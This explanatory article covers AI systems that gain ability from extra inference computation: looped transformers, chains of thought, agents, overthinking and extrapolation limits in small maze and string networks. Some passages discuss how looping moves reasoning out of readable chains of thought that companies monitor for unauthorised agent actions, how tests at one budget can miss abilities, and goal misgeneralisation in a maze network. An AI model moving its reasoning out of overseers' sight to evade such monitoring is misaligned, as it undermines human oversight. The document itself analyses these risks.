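# Safety implications of AI systems that become more capable when they compute for longer

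## What it means to compute for longer at test time

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, which are arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its own parameters and passes a new list to the next layer, until the last layer produces an output such as a label for a picture or a prediction of the next word. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs on many examples with the desired outputs and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The developers then fix the parameters and run the network on new inputs. Engineers call this stage inference, and researchers who evaluate networks also call it test time.

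Most of the familiar ways to improve a network apply during training, such as using more parameters, more examples, or more computation to fit the parameters to the examples. A system with frozen parameters can also do better if it computes for longer on a task. Its inference budget is the amount of computation it may use on one task after training. Depending on the system, people measure this budget in passes through a block of layers, pieces of text, actions, or money. How much a larger budget helps depends on what the extra computation does, and some of that computation is not in a form people can read.

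### Why an ordinary network does a fixed amount of sequential work

In a feed-forward network, the signal passes through each layer once, in order. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, took the number of layer-to-layer transformations as the obvious measure of computation time, and pointed out that experimenters had to set this number in advance, regardless of the input's difficulty. A network with 44 layers performs 44 sequential steps whether a maze is easy or hard. Wider layers add arithmetic to every step, which a graphics processor can do in parallel, but step 30 still cannot start until step 29 has finished.

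The same holds for the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), represents each token by a list of numbers, and combines information across these lists through an operation called attention. A longer text gives it more lists to process side by side, but the number of layers stays the same. This is why *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard transformer as having constant depth.

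Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes this limit precise. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem inherently serial if no circuit of reasonable width can solve it in a number of steps that grows slowly, as a power of the logarithm of the input size. One example is Rule 110, a row of cells that changes step by step according to eight simple rules. Finding a cell's state after N steps requires, in general, working through the steps. Earlier proofs show that transformers of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which contains problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. Inherently serial problems lie outside this class.

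The result rests on the widely held assumption that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions have no fast parallel ones. It implies that for such problems no fixed depth is enough for instances of every size, and that a system needs some way to lengthen its chain of steps. But the result concerns the worst case. Liu and colleagues note that a parallel shortcut may solve most of the instances that come up in practice, or give an answer that is close enough, so the theory does not predict that a particular network will fail on a particular puzzle.

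### Reusing the same layers

One way is to run some of the layers again. In a weight-tied model, also known as a recurrent or looped model, a single block of layers with a single set of parameters is applied several times to its own output. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, write such a network as

f(x; m) = h(r^m(p(x)))

Here x is the problem, for instance an image of a maze. The encoder p turns it into an internal state, a large array of numbers. The shared block r turns this state into a new one of the same shape, so its output can serve as its next input. One such pass is an iteration, or loop, and r^m means m iterations in a row, so r²(s) is r(r(s)). We call m the loop count. After the last iteration, the output head h turns the state into an answer. Bansal and colleagues hold the maximum m constant during training and can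 then raise it at test time without changing any parameters. A feed-forward network can't be extended this way, because each of its layers has learned to work on the output of the layer just before it.

A network's effective depth is the number of layers a signal passes through, counting repeats. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) calculate it for a small network that processes strings of bits. The network has one encoder layer, a four-layer block that it repeats, and a three-layer head. Its effective depth is 1 + 10 × 4 + 3 = 44 with ten iterations of the block and 84 with twenty, but in both cases it stores parameters for only eight layers.

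The same count works for language models. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compares models that all have two opening layers, two closing layers and an effective depth of 20. The middle accounts for the other 16, with eight layers run twice, four run four times, or two run eight times. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes two published models. Huginn loops a core of four layers between two opening and two closing layers, so 16 iterations give an effective depth of 68. Ouro loops its entire stack of 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192. Effective depth alone does not measure ability. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, runs 22 layers twice for an effective depth of 44, the same as the small bit-string network.

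Looping saves storage. According to *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026), L passes through a block need about L times the computation of one pass, while the number of stored parameters stays the same. Waiting time also grows, because each iteration can start only after the previous one ends. A standard implementation also needs R times the working memory for R loops, because it keeps separate records of earlier tokens for every loop, according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026). A looped model therefore takes fewer resources to run than a conventional one only where it matches a conventional model of greater effective depth.

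### Inside the network, in text, and in the world

Looping is one of three ways an AI system can iterate. The others are writing text, as a language model does, and taking actions, as an agent does. The three differ in what passes from one step to the next, who controls how long the process runs, and what an observer can read.

The network passes its internal state from one iteration to the next. The designer may fix the number of iterations, as in Ouro, which uses four, or let whoever runs the model choose it, as in Huginn. A learned stopping rule can also set it. Graves added a halting unit to a recurrent network and penalised extra steps during training. Dehghani and colleagues applied the idea separately to each position in a text, so that an ambiguous word could receive more iterations than a plain one. In *PonderNet*, by Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), the network outputs a probability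 of stopping at each step. On a task of telling odd from even counts, it was almost perfectly accurate on larger inputs than it had seen in training, while Graves's method did no better than chance. The iterations produce no text under any of these methods. An observer with access to the model can record the activations, the numbers that make up the internal state, but has to work out what they mean. Researchers call such intermediate computation latent reasoning.

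A language model can also iterate by writing tokens. It produces one token per pass, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text. Reasoning models use this to write out a chain of thought, the working that precedes the answer. Later passes can use stored records of the computation on earlier tokens, but a result from the top of the network can return to the bottom only as a written token. Each new token then passes through all the layers, so a model of fixed depth can do more sequential work than a single pass allows.

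Several parties share control over the length of a chain of thought. The model ends it by producing a stop marker. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the amount of reasoning as adaptive, with an effort setting that lets the user raise or lower it. OpenAI offers effort levels from "none" to "max", though the available levels vary by model, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't support "none". Someone who controls the text generation can also override the model. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes budget forcing, which cuts reasoning short by inserting the stop marker, or prolongs it by suppressing the marker and adding the word "Wait".

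A chain of thought can in principle be read, but not everyone has access to it. Docker, whose software runs agents on other companies' models, notes that newer Claude models hide their thinking by default from programs that call them, and that its software requests summaries instead. Even when the text is available, it may not faithfully reflect what drives the answer.

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a repeated cycle of actions and observations. Raschka describes this cycle in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* for a model that learns to operate a computer. The surrounding software, or harness, supplies a screenshot, and the model outputs a click or a key press. The harness carries out that action and returns a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the task succeeds or fails. The session record and the computer's changed state, including saved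 files and sent messages, carry over from step to step. The operator can cap the number of steps, the running time or the bill. An observer can read the commands and their results, and often inspect the effects directly.

These forms of iteration can occur inside one another. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that its models can reason between tool calls. Each token of that reasoning may involve several loops inside the network. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions, writes 1,000 tokens before each, and has an effective depth of 44 layers with ten loops. It performs 2.2 million layer steps in sequence and produces 50,000 readable tokens, with at most 44 layers of unwritten computation between consecutive tokens. If the loop count rises to twenty, the transcript may be just as long, but that maximum rises to 84 layers. Opaque serial depth measures how long these stretches of unwritten computation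 can be.

This is why looping made the news in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model used it, under the name "recurrent depth". Companies read chains of thought to catch agents that take unauthorised actions. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, writes that several safety experts feared other companies would follow OpenAI and move ever more reasoning out of the text, even if Astra's own reasoning remained readable. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use of looping for that reason. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra loops, but found no official confirmation. OpenAI's chief scientist had said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka notes that this would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

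### One long attempt or many separate ones

A system can use 100,000 tokens for one long chain of thought or for a hundred short ones. Computation is sequential when later steps build on the results of earlier ones, and parallel when a system makes several independent attempts and then combines them, for example by taking the most common answer (majority voting) or by having a checker pick the best. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with Sudoku. A hundred easy puzzles may take as much total work as one very hard puzzle. A hundred helpers can divide up the easy puzzles, but they are little help on the hard one because each blank depends on the others.

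Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, proved a version of this intuition. Their task has two separate paths of L steps each, with the points numbered at random, and the goal is to tell which of two endpoints lies on the same path as a given start. An algorithm that can look up only the neighbours of one point at a time can always find the answer with L − 1 look-ups. With (L − 2)/2 look-ups or fewer it is right exactly half the time, and a majority vote over a thousand such attempts is no more accurate. Applying this result to language models requires assuming that each piece of a chain of thought does about as much work as one look-up, which Mirtaheri and colleagues defend only as a useful simplification. Their experiments on related graphs support it. Both small transformers that they trained themselves and an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters needed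 a large increase in the number of attempts to make up for slightly shorter chains. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a similar result for long step-by-step tasks, where majority voting improved a Gemma 3 model only marginally, although it used as many tokens as the far more successful chain of thought.

The ranking can reverse on competition problems. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of using extra computation in 2025 models, on 30 mathematics questions and 167 programming questions. Independent attempts did better than a series of revisions in which the model was shown its earlier answers. The gap persisted when the revised answers were also put to a vote, so voting was not the main cause. Adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant program code made no real difference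 to accuracy, so the longer input was not the main cause either. But the revised answers resembled one another more closely than independent ones did, and the models wrote much less reasoning once they were shown an earlier answer. In one series, a model gave 147 as both its seventh and eighth answers, with nearly the same argument, when the correct answer was 735.

The two sets of results are compatible because every attempt in Gu and colleagues' experiments was a full chain of thought. A problem with many dependent steps requires a chain of some minimum length, and extra attempts barely help if they are shorter than that. Once single attempts are long enough to succeed occasionally, starting over may help more than reviewing the previous answer. Token count alone does not distinguish these cases.

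### What a test at one budget covers

Companies and governments test AI systems before release to learn, among other things, whether a system could help with a cyberattack and whether it refuses harmful requests. The result of such a test describes the system at the inference budget used. The maze-solving networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues, for example, went from solving about half of a set of large mazes to solving more than 70% with five additional iterations and no retraining. A weak score may therefore mean that the system lacks an ability, or that the tester stopped the computation too early. Likewise, a model that behaves well at one loop count may behave better, worse or the same at another.

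A safety tester therefore has to ask what range of compute budgets the system will be run with, and how its abilities and behavior change across that range. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can limit the range, but anyone who downloads the parameters of a model with an adjustable loop count can run it for as many iterations as they are willing to pay for.

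## Small recurrent networks that solve harder problems with more iterations

Much of the evidence that a frozen network can solve harder problems by running longer comes from three kinds of puzzle that a group centred on the University of Maryland released in 2021. The networks are tiny by current standards. One maze solver, which later studies re-tested, has 0.78 million parameters and trains in at most eight hours on a single graphics card. The puzzles suit this research because experimenters can set their difficulty and check every answer exactly.

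### Puzzles with adjustable difficulty

The simplest task is the prefix sum. The network receives a string of zeros and ones and must output, for each position, whether the number of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0). *Deep Thinking Systems* (Schwarzschild, 2023), a doctoral dissertation on these experiments, gives the example of 1, 0, 1, 1, for which the correct output is 1, 1, 0, 1. A few lines of code can solve the task for a string of any length. Longer strings take more steps, so length serves as the measure of difficulty.

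In the maze task, the network receives an image of a maze with a marked start and end, and must label each pixel as on or off the route between them. The mazes contain no loops, so exactly one route connects any two open squares. Larger mazes count as harder.

The chess task uses puzzles from the website Lichess. Given a position, the network must mark the squares where the best move starts and ends. Lichess rates each puzzle by how well players of known strength do on it, so the puzzles can be sorted from easy to hard. Harder chess puzzles are not larger, as harder strings and mazes are, because the board always has 64 squares.

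### Running past the training depth

Schwarzschild's dissertation also covers an earlier comparison of recurrent and feed-forward networks on problems of the same difficulty as the training examples. The recurrent networks, which reuse layers, classified images and solved mazes about as well as feed-forward networks of equal effective depth, often with far fewer parameters.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested networks on harder problems than they had trained on. The networks trained on 32-bit strings, 9×9 mazes and the 600,000 easiest chess puzzles, and the tests used longer strings, 13×13 mazes and harder puzzles. One comparison, on 40-bit strings, gave recurrent and feed-forward networks equal effective depths of 40, 44 and 48 layers, which for the recurrent networks means nine, ten and eleven iterations. On the 13×13 mazes, recurrent networks beat feed-forward ones over a range of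 effective depths.

The recurrent networks improved further when they ran for more iterations than in training. Accuracy rose above 90% on longer strings and above 70% on the 13×13 mazes with five more iterations. Accuracy also rose on the harder chess puzzles.

These results depend partly on a rule for choosing which iteration to read. Schwarzschild and colleagues set a maximum number of iterations and took the answer from the most confident one, where the network's probabilities for each bit or pixel were closest to 0 or 1. The rule does not use the correct answer, so it also works on new problems. But it can hide the loss of a correct solution. If a network solves a maze at iteration 25 and has lost the solution by iteration 40, the rule may still return the output from iteration 25, and accuracy appears to hold steady as the maximum rises.

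### Overthinking

Bansal and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, found this kind of failure when they ran the networks for longer. Their plain recurrent networks, trained with 30 iterations on 32-bit strings, reached a peak accuracy of 95% on 48-bit strings at iteration 42. Accuracy then fell sharply, a problem they named overthinking. It also occurred on 24-bit strings, which are easier than the training examples, so overthinking is not limited to inputs that are too hard for the network. Using the output from the most confident iteration reduced the loss of accuracy only slightly.

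One reason too many iterations can hurt performance is that a plain recurrent network receives the problem only once, at the start. After that, its only record of the maze or string is its internal state, which each iteration rewrites, so a small distortion in one iteration carries into the next. Without a remedy, the change in the state from one iteration to the next grew enormously instead of shrinking. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports that looped transformers also benefit from extra iterations but do worse with too many.

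### Input recall and the progressive loss

Bansal and colleagues made two changes. The first, input recall, supplies the original problem again at every iteration. If s_k is the internal state after k iterations and x is the problem, the update becomes

s_k = r([s_{k−1}, x])

where the square brackets mean that the two arrays are joined before they enter the shared block r. An additional layer brings the joined array back to the size of the state. If an iteration damages some information about the maze, the next one can take it from x again. Recall has remained important in newer designs. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, found that when they removed an extra injection of the input from their model, its shared block learned to pass the state on unchanged, and the model solved nothing.

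The other change, the progressive loss, makes the network continue from partly finished work during training. This discourages behaviour tied to particular iterations, such as an operation that the network performs only at the fifth. A network that always trains with 30 iterations can learn such behaviour, which may produce the right answer at iteration 30 but nothing useful at iteration 300.

For each batch of examples, the training algorithm draws a random number n of initial iterations and a random number k of further ones, with n + k no larger than the maximum m. It runs the first n iterations without recording gradients, the quantities used to adjust each parameter. It then runs k more iterations with gradients and compares the output with the correct solution. If n is 12 and k is 7, for example, the network has to produce the solution at iteration 19, but the algorithm corrects only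 what the block did in the last seven iterations. Because the starting point keeps changing, the block has to learn an operation that improves a partial solution at any stage.

The algorithm also runs the network for all m iterations in the ordinary way, and combines the two errors:

L = (1 − α) · L_full + α · L_progressive

The weight α sets how much the progressive part counts. The best value was 1 for strings, 0.5 for chess and 0.01 for mazes.

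### How far the networks extrapolated

The table shows the peak accuracy of each kind of network in percent, averaged over training runs. All the recurrent networks used at most 30 iterations in training, and the feed-forward networks have the same effective depth as a plain recurrent network run for 30 iterations. A string or maze counts as solved only if every bit or pixel is right.

| Test problems | Feed-forward | Plain recurrent | With progressive loss | With recall | With both |
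|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48-bit strings | 27 | 95 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| 512-bit strings | 0 | 0 | 11 | 96 | 97 |
| 13×13 mazes | 38 | 86 | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| 59×59 mazes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83 | 97 |
| Harder chess puzzles | 61 | 79 | 82 | 82 | 83 |

The feed-forward networks solved no 512-bit strings, but this is weak evidence of how well they learned, because they had too few layers for the task. Each layer combines a position only with its close neighbours, so a signal can cross about 124 positions in 124 layers, and the last bit of the answer depends on a bit 511 positions away. The 48-bit result is better evidence, because there the network had enough layers to carry the signal. It had solved nearly all 32-bit strings but solved only 27% of the 48-bit strings.

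On strings and mazes, recall accounts for most of the gain. The progressive loss made little difference to peak accuracy on 512-bit strings, but roughly halved the iterations needed to reach the peak, from 466 to 237. On 59×59 mazes, it mainly made training more dependable. Average accuracy rose from 83% to 97%, and the variation between runs fell from about 15 percentage points to less than one. These averages exclude runs that failed to reach 99% accuracy on their own training examples, including one in five of the maze networks with recall and about half of the chess networks.

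Bansal and colleagues' maze networks, trained on 9×9 mazes, solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201 with about 2,000 iterations, an effective depth of more than 10,000 layers. Of the 26 failures, 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464. One network also solved a maze of size 801×801. Accuracy did not fall with more iterations, so a user could choose a generous number in advance and did not need a rule for when to stop.

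The chess networks gained much less. Recall or the progressive loss alone raised peak accuracy by about three points, and the combination raised it by four. The combination mainly helped by keeping accuracy stable, whereas the other recurrent networks became less accurate after about 70 iterations. Part of the recurrent networks' lead over the feed-forward network was also present on easy puzzles, where they scored 93–94% and it scored 83%. On still harder puzzles, accuracy reached a limit that Bansal and colleagues did not explain. Viakhirev and colleagues distinguish problems with a larger input from problems of the same size that need a deeper computation, which may matter here. A network that solves large mazes can apply its procedure over a wider area, but that may not help it find a deeper combination of moves on the same 64 squares.

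Success at one problem size also does not guarantee success at a larger one. Bansal and colleagues tried another training objective, which weighted errors at later iterations more heavily to discourage long runs. The resulting maze network solved 94% of 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 mazes. Someone who tested it only up to 33×33 would have concluded that it extrapolated well.

The progressive loss combines a random stopping point with a block on gradients from the early iterations, and it is less clear which of the two helps. The evidence is better for the random stopping point. When Bansal and colleagues kept it but always set n to zero, so that no gradients were blocked, accuracy on 512-bit strings averaged 90% instead of 97%. The results varied by about six points between runs, so this is weak evidence in favour of the block. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*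 (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for looped transformers trained to follow the rules of a small machine through 32 steps. With the gradient block, two of three models never solved more than 60% of the examples, and the third fell from 100% at iterations 40–48 to 27% by iteration 96. With the same stopping points and full gradients, all three models learned the task and still solved 98% at iteration 64. The architecture and the task both differ from those of the original experiments, so the value of blocking gradients probably depends on the model.

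### Erasing, swapping and freezing the internal state

High accuracy on huge mazes suggests that the network has learned a repeatable procedure, but does not show what the procedure is. Bansal and colleagues investigated this by changing the networks' state while they worked on 13×13 mazes.

When they added random noise after the first iteration, networks with recall still solved all the mazes. The average number of iterations needed rose from 24 to 36 without the progressive loss, and from 22 to 25 with it. They also let networks run for 50 iterations, which was long enough to solve the maze, and then replaced the whole state with zeros. The networks with recall rebuilt the solution from the input. In another test, they replaced the state after 50 iterations with one from a different maze. The output returned to the solution to the input maze in 97% of cases without the progressive loss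 and 100% with it.

Networks without recall scored zero on the noise and swap tests. Failure on the swap test was inevitable, since these networks no longer receive the original maze and so cannot return to it. The recovery of the networks with recall is more informative. It shows that successive iterations move the state towards the solution of the problem currently in the input, even from a bad starting point, rather than simply preserving an answer computed early on.

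Changes to the input itself support this account. When Bansal and colleagues moved the end of a solved maze two steps closer to the start, the networks corrected the path within a few iterations. When they flipped one bit of a solved string, recovery time fell steadily as the flipped bit got closer to the end of the string. We would expect this from a procedure that passes corrections along the string, because a flipped bit affects only the outputs from its own position onwards.

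Bansal and colleagues concluded from the experiments that the networks converge to a fixed point, an internal state that a further iteration leaves unchanged, and keep the solution once they reach it. Zhou and colleagues re-tested this with the released maze network. It solved all 32 of their 9×9 mazes at every iteration from 25 to 120, so it did keep its answers. They then froze each pixel's state as soon as its answer became final, after about six iterations on average, while the rest of the network kept running. The network solved none of the 32 mazes. It solved 28 when they waited two more iterations before freezing each pixel, and all 32 when they waited four.

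Storing the answers outside the network, without interfering with its state, gave 32 solved mazes, so the answers were correct when they appeared. But neighbouring pixels take a pixel's state as input, and evidently need the updates it receives after that pixel's answer has settled. The test covers only one trained network and a small set of mazes, but it suggests a risk for methods that save computation by halting each position separately. The rest of the network may still need further updates at a position after its answer has stopped changing.

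### Did the maze network learn an algorithm?

A researcher at the non-profit FAR AI trained the same kind of network on 9×9 mazes, ran it on a 33×33 maze and plotted its output after each of 40 iterations. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes the procedure that these plots suggest. The network first detects dead ends, which are open squares with walls on three sides, and marks them as off the route. The marking then spreads back along each corridor to a junction, and continues past the junction only once all but one of its branches have been marked. Branches that lead to the start or end of the maze stay unmarked, so only the route remains when the process finishes.

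Dead-end filling is a known way to solve mazes by hand. It also explains why more iterations help, since a longer corridor takes longer to fill. But it relies on the maze having no loops. A loop has no dead end, so the procedure leaves it unfilled, even if it contains a detour.

*On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) tested the released network on mazes that differed from the training examples in ways other than size. The paper first confirmed the original result. With 3,000 iterations, the network solved all 100 mazes at each size tested, from 9×9 to 99×99.

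In all the training mazes, the start was at a dead end, with a single open neighbour. Knutson and colleagues then allowed the start to have several open neighbours, a change that a person who knew how to solve mazes would hardly notice. Accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and extra iterations did not recover the loss. The failure rate stayed about the same in larger mazes, but rose with the number of openings around the start. Many of the mistakes in their examples were at the start square or right next to it.

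Opening some walls at random, which creates loops, reduced accuracy more. Accuracy fell quickly as the number of loops grew, and the output did not change after 30 iterations. In its wrong answers, the network left the loops in place, as dead-end filling does. Knutson and colleagues programmed dead-end filling and compared it with the network on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The outputs matched on 98.8% of the mazes, including some that both got wrong.

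This is good evidence that the network learned something close to dead-end filling, at least for mazes that start at a dead end. True dead-end filling also works when the start has several neighbours, but the network often fails in those cases, so Knutson and colleagues conclude that it "partially" learned an algorithm.

The errors on mazes with loops also illustrate a wider safety problem. In the training mazes, removing every dead end produces the same picture as finding the shortest route, so training gave the network no reason to learn one rather than the other. In mazes with loops the results differ, and the network removes dead ends. Knutson and colleagues suggest that this may be a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system pursues a goal that matched the intended one during training but departs from it in new conditions. Running the network for longer gives it more time to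 carry out the procedure it learned, but does not replace that procedure with the one the developers wanted. A test that varied only maze size and the number of iterations would therefore have missed the problem.

Knutson and colleagues retrained the network on 9×9 mazes, opening each wall with a small probability to create loops. A probability of only 1% sharply raised the network's overall accuracy on a varied set of test mazes. But as they added more loops to the training mazes, the network became worse at extrapolating to larger ones, and its output no longer resembled any procedure that they could identify. The version trained without loops remained the best at solving large mazes.

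Their study also corrected the account of convergence. They recorded the original network's internal state from iteration 3,001 to 3,400. On 9×9 mazes, the state reached a fixed point in only 15 of 100 cases, and on sizes from 19×19 to 59×59 it never did. In most cases the state alternated between two points, and in a few it moved between two closed loops. The answers were still correct because the output head turned the different states into the same picture.

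Bansal and colleagues had seen the state change less and less over about the first 150 iterations, which is compatible with it later settling into a small oscillation. Whether the state stops changing or keeps oscillating matters when choosing a stopping rule, because a common rule ends the computation once successive states are nearly identical. A network that alternates between two states may never meet that condition, even when its answer is right.

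A network can also settle into a state that gives a wrong answer. Knutson and colleagues tested a second maze network, PI-Net, which was trained to reach the same final state from different starting points. It reached a fixed point on every 69×69 maze they examined, but did not solve all mazes of that size.

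## Why extra iterations help, stall or do harm

With extra iterations, some of the small networks in the previous section solved mazes far larger than those they trained on, others found the right answer and then lost it, and some kept iterating to no effect. In 2026 several groups worked out why, using tasks simple enough that they could follow what each iteration contributes. In all these tasks, the outcome depends on what the network learned to do in a single iteration. That depends on how many iterations it ran in training and which outputs counted towards its training error.

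### A window of useful loop counts

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the most complete account, a mathematical one, in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*. They studied a simplified looped transformer that receives a graph, which is a set of points joined by links, and must state for every pair of points whether a chain of links connects them. They proved that a network trained with K loops answers correctly for a given graph over a range of loop counts, called the extrapolation window, and that this range usually has an upper limit.

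The input is a matrix P with one row for each vertex. Multiplying by P spreads weight from each vertex to its neighbours. On a simple path, a vertex in the middle keeps half its weight and passes a quarter to each side. Weight never crosses between disconnected parts of the graph, so after enough steps it is spread evenly over each connected part. Each loop multiplies three copies of the current state together, which triples both the number of spreading steps and the greatest distance that information can travel. After T loops, the number of steps is 3^T.

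Training adds a bias to this process. Under the paper's assumptions, everything the network learns comes down to a single number γ, and its state after T loops is

H_T = E + γ^((3^T − 1)/2) · (P^(3^T) − E)

Here E is a table whose entries all equal 1/N, where N is the number of vertices, so it holds no information about the graph. With γ = 1, the network would keep spreading weight correctly however many loops it ran. But K loops do not spread the weight quite evenly over the training graphs, and shrinking the graph-specific part of the state slightly reduces the resulting error, so training ends with γ just below 1. This hardly matters after K loops, but the exponent roughly triples with every further loop, so the state moves towards E, in which every vertex appears to be connected to every other.

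To read out an answer, the network divides the entry for two vertices by the square root of the product of their diagonal entries, and declares them connected if this score exceeds a threshold τ. All its answers for a graph are correct if

T > log₃( ln[s(1 + τ)/(1 − τ)] / (−ln ρ) )

and

T < log₃( 1 + (3^K − 1)/ln(1 + δ/κ) · ln[1 + τN/((1 − τ)s)] )

The lower limit depends only on the test graph and the threshold. It uses s, the number of vertices in the largest connected part, and ρ, the fraction of the slowest-fading unevenness that remains after one spreading step. Long, thin graphs have a ρ close to 1, so they need more loops. The upper limit also depends on training, through δ, the squared error that remains after K loops, and κ, the average number of connected parts beyond the first.

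Yang and colleagues illustrate the window with a network trained with K = 3 on eight separate paths of four vertices and tested on two paths of 16. Both have N = 32, and all their experiments use τ = 0.5. For a path of v vertices, the slowest unevenness is multiplied by cos²(π/2v) at each step, which is 0.8536 for four vertices. After 27 steps the squared error is 0.8536^54, or about 0.000193 per path, so δ is 0.00155 for the eight paths and, with κ = 7, δ/κ is 0.000221. For the test paths, s is 16 and ρ is 0.9904. The lower limit is log₃(ln 48 / 0.00965) = 5.46, and the upper limit is log₃(1 + 26/0.000221 × ln 3) = 10.71. The formulas therefore guarantee a correct answer for any loop count from 6 to 10.

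The scores themselves show what goes wrong on either side.

| Loops | Spreading steps | Weight on the graph-specific part | Score for the two ends of one path | Score for vertices on different paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 0.999 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.998 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 729 | 0.994 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 177,147 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

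With four loops, some weight travels the 15 links from one end of a path to the other, but not enough to pass the threshold. With eleven, the network connects every vertex to every other. Five loops also work, although the formula does not guarantee that they will. Its limits are sufficient conditions and somewhat conservative. Yang and colleagues found the same on random graphs of 128 vertices, where a wider range of loop counts worked than the formula guaranteed.

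The upper limit depends on the test graph only through s. When s takes its largest possible value, 32, the limit is 10.29. A developer who knew only the training data could therefore fix the loop count at ten, and the network would be right on every 32-vertex graph whose lower limit is below ten.

Training with more loops leaves less error and so raises the upper limit, but it can also make training fail. From one starting point, networks with up to four training loops reached the best possible γ, while those with six or eight barely improved. The proof also covers only a simplified transformer, without the softmax function and feed-forward layers a normal one has, and it assumes unlimited training data. It does show that overthinking can happen without a separate malfunction, because in this network the same rule that solves larger graphs eventually ruins the answer.

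### Settling, marginal and drifting states

Some networks have no upper limit of this kind, because their internal state stops changing. In several hundred small networks of different designs, Viakhirev and colleagues estimated how fast a tiny difference between two internal states grows or shrinks per iteration, on a logarithmic scale where zero means no change. They call a network "settling" if the rate is below −0.05, "drifting" if above 0.05, and "marginal" in between.

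They also tested larger inputs separately from deeper problems of the same size. In one experiment, networks had to find which points of a graph can be reached from a starting point. Networks that did well on graphs of the training size solved none of the larger ones. On graphs of the training size, networks that settled could still handle longer routes than any in training. Extra iterations repeat the learned operation but cannot make it work at a new size, so the main experiments kept the input size fixed.

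One of the tasks was 9×9 Sudoku, where more empty cells made a puzzle harder. The networks trained with 16 iterations on puzzles with up to half the cells empty. On the first harder level, the main design solved 19% of puzzles with 16 iterations and 34% with the best number of iterations up to 128. Only about 6% of these puzzles had a unique solution, and any valid solution counted as correct, so the gain mostly reflects finding some legal way to fill the grid rather than deducing the only one.

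The training objective of this design included a fixed-point term, which penalises the size of the last change in the internal state. Without that term, the network drifted instead of settling, and solved at most 3% of the harder Sudokus at any number of iterations. On the reachability task, networks without the term had slightly higher best accuracy (97% against 92%) but lost up to 37 percentage points by iteration 128. On binary addition with long carries, adding the term to a generic recurrent network raised its best accuracy from 12% to 88% and stopped accuracy from falling at high iteration counts. However, adding it to another type of network stopped that network from learning even the training examples in all ten runs.

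Across all the runs that had learned their task, none of the 17 settling networks lost more than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy from extra iterations. About 30% of the marginal networks and 22% of the drifting ones lost more than ten points. The evidence that settling networks also gain accuracy is weaker. When Viakhirev and colleagues accounted for many runs sharing a task and a design, the pooled relationship between settling and gains was no longer statistically significant.

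### When further iterations can no longer change the answer

A short proof explains why settling protects an answer. The internal state is a point in a high-dimensional space, and each iteration moves it. The output head divides this space into regions, each of which gives one answer. Let the margin μ be the distance from the current state to the nearest point where the answer changes, and let R be the total length of all remaining moves.

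Suppose R, the total distance the state can still travel, is smaller than μ, the distance from its present position to the nearest point where the answer changes. The state can't end up further from its present position than the distance it travels, so it stays within R of that position however many iterations follow. Since R is smaller than μ, the state never reaches a point where the answer changes, so the current answer is final.

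If each move is a fixed fraction of the one before, R is easy to calculate. Suppose the first move has length 1, each later move is 90% as long as the previous one, and the margin is 0.5. After t iterations the remaining distance is 10 × 0.9^t, which falls below 0.5 at iteration 29. With a slower decay or a smaller margin, this happens later, which would explain why the answers to hard problems often take longer to stabilise.

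If a state's future moves add up to an infinite distance, an answer that has stayed the same for a thousand iterations may still change at the next. Viakhirev and colleagues give the example of a state that moves steadily towards a boundary by a small distance c. From a distance D, it takes about D/c iterations to cross, and the answer stays the same until then. The answer can also change when the moves shrink towards zero, because their sum may still be infinite, as it is for moves of length 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Nobody can observe all future moves, so applying the result means assuming that the decay seen so far will continue.

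The proof does not establish whether the final answer is right. When Viakhirev and colleagues removed the part of their design that passes information along the rows, columns and boxes of the Sudoku grid, the network settled faster than any other version but solved no puzzles. More iterations would neither help nor harm such a network.

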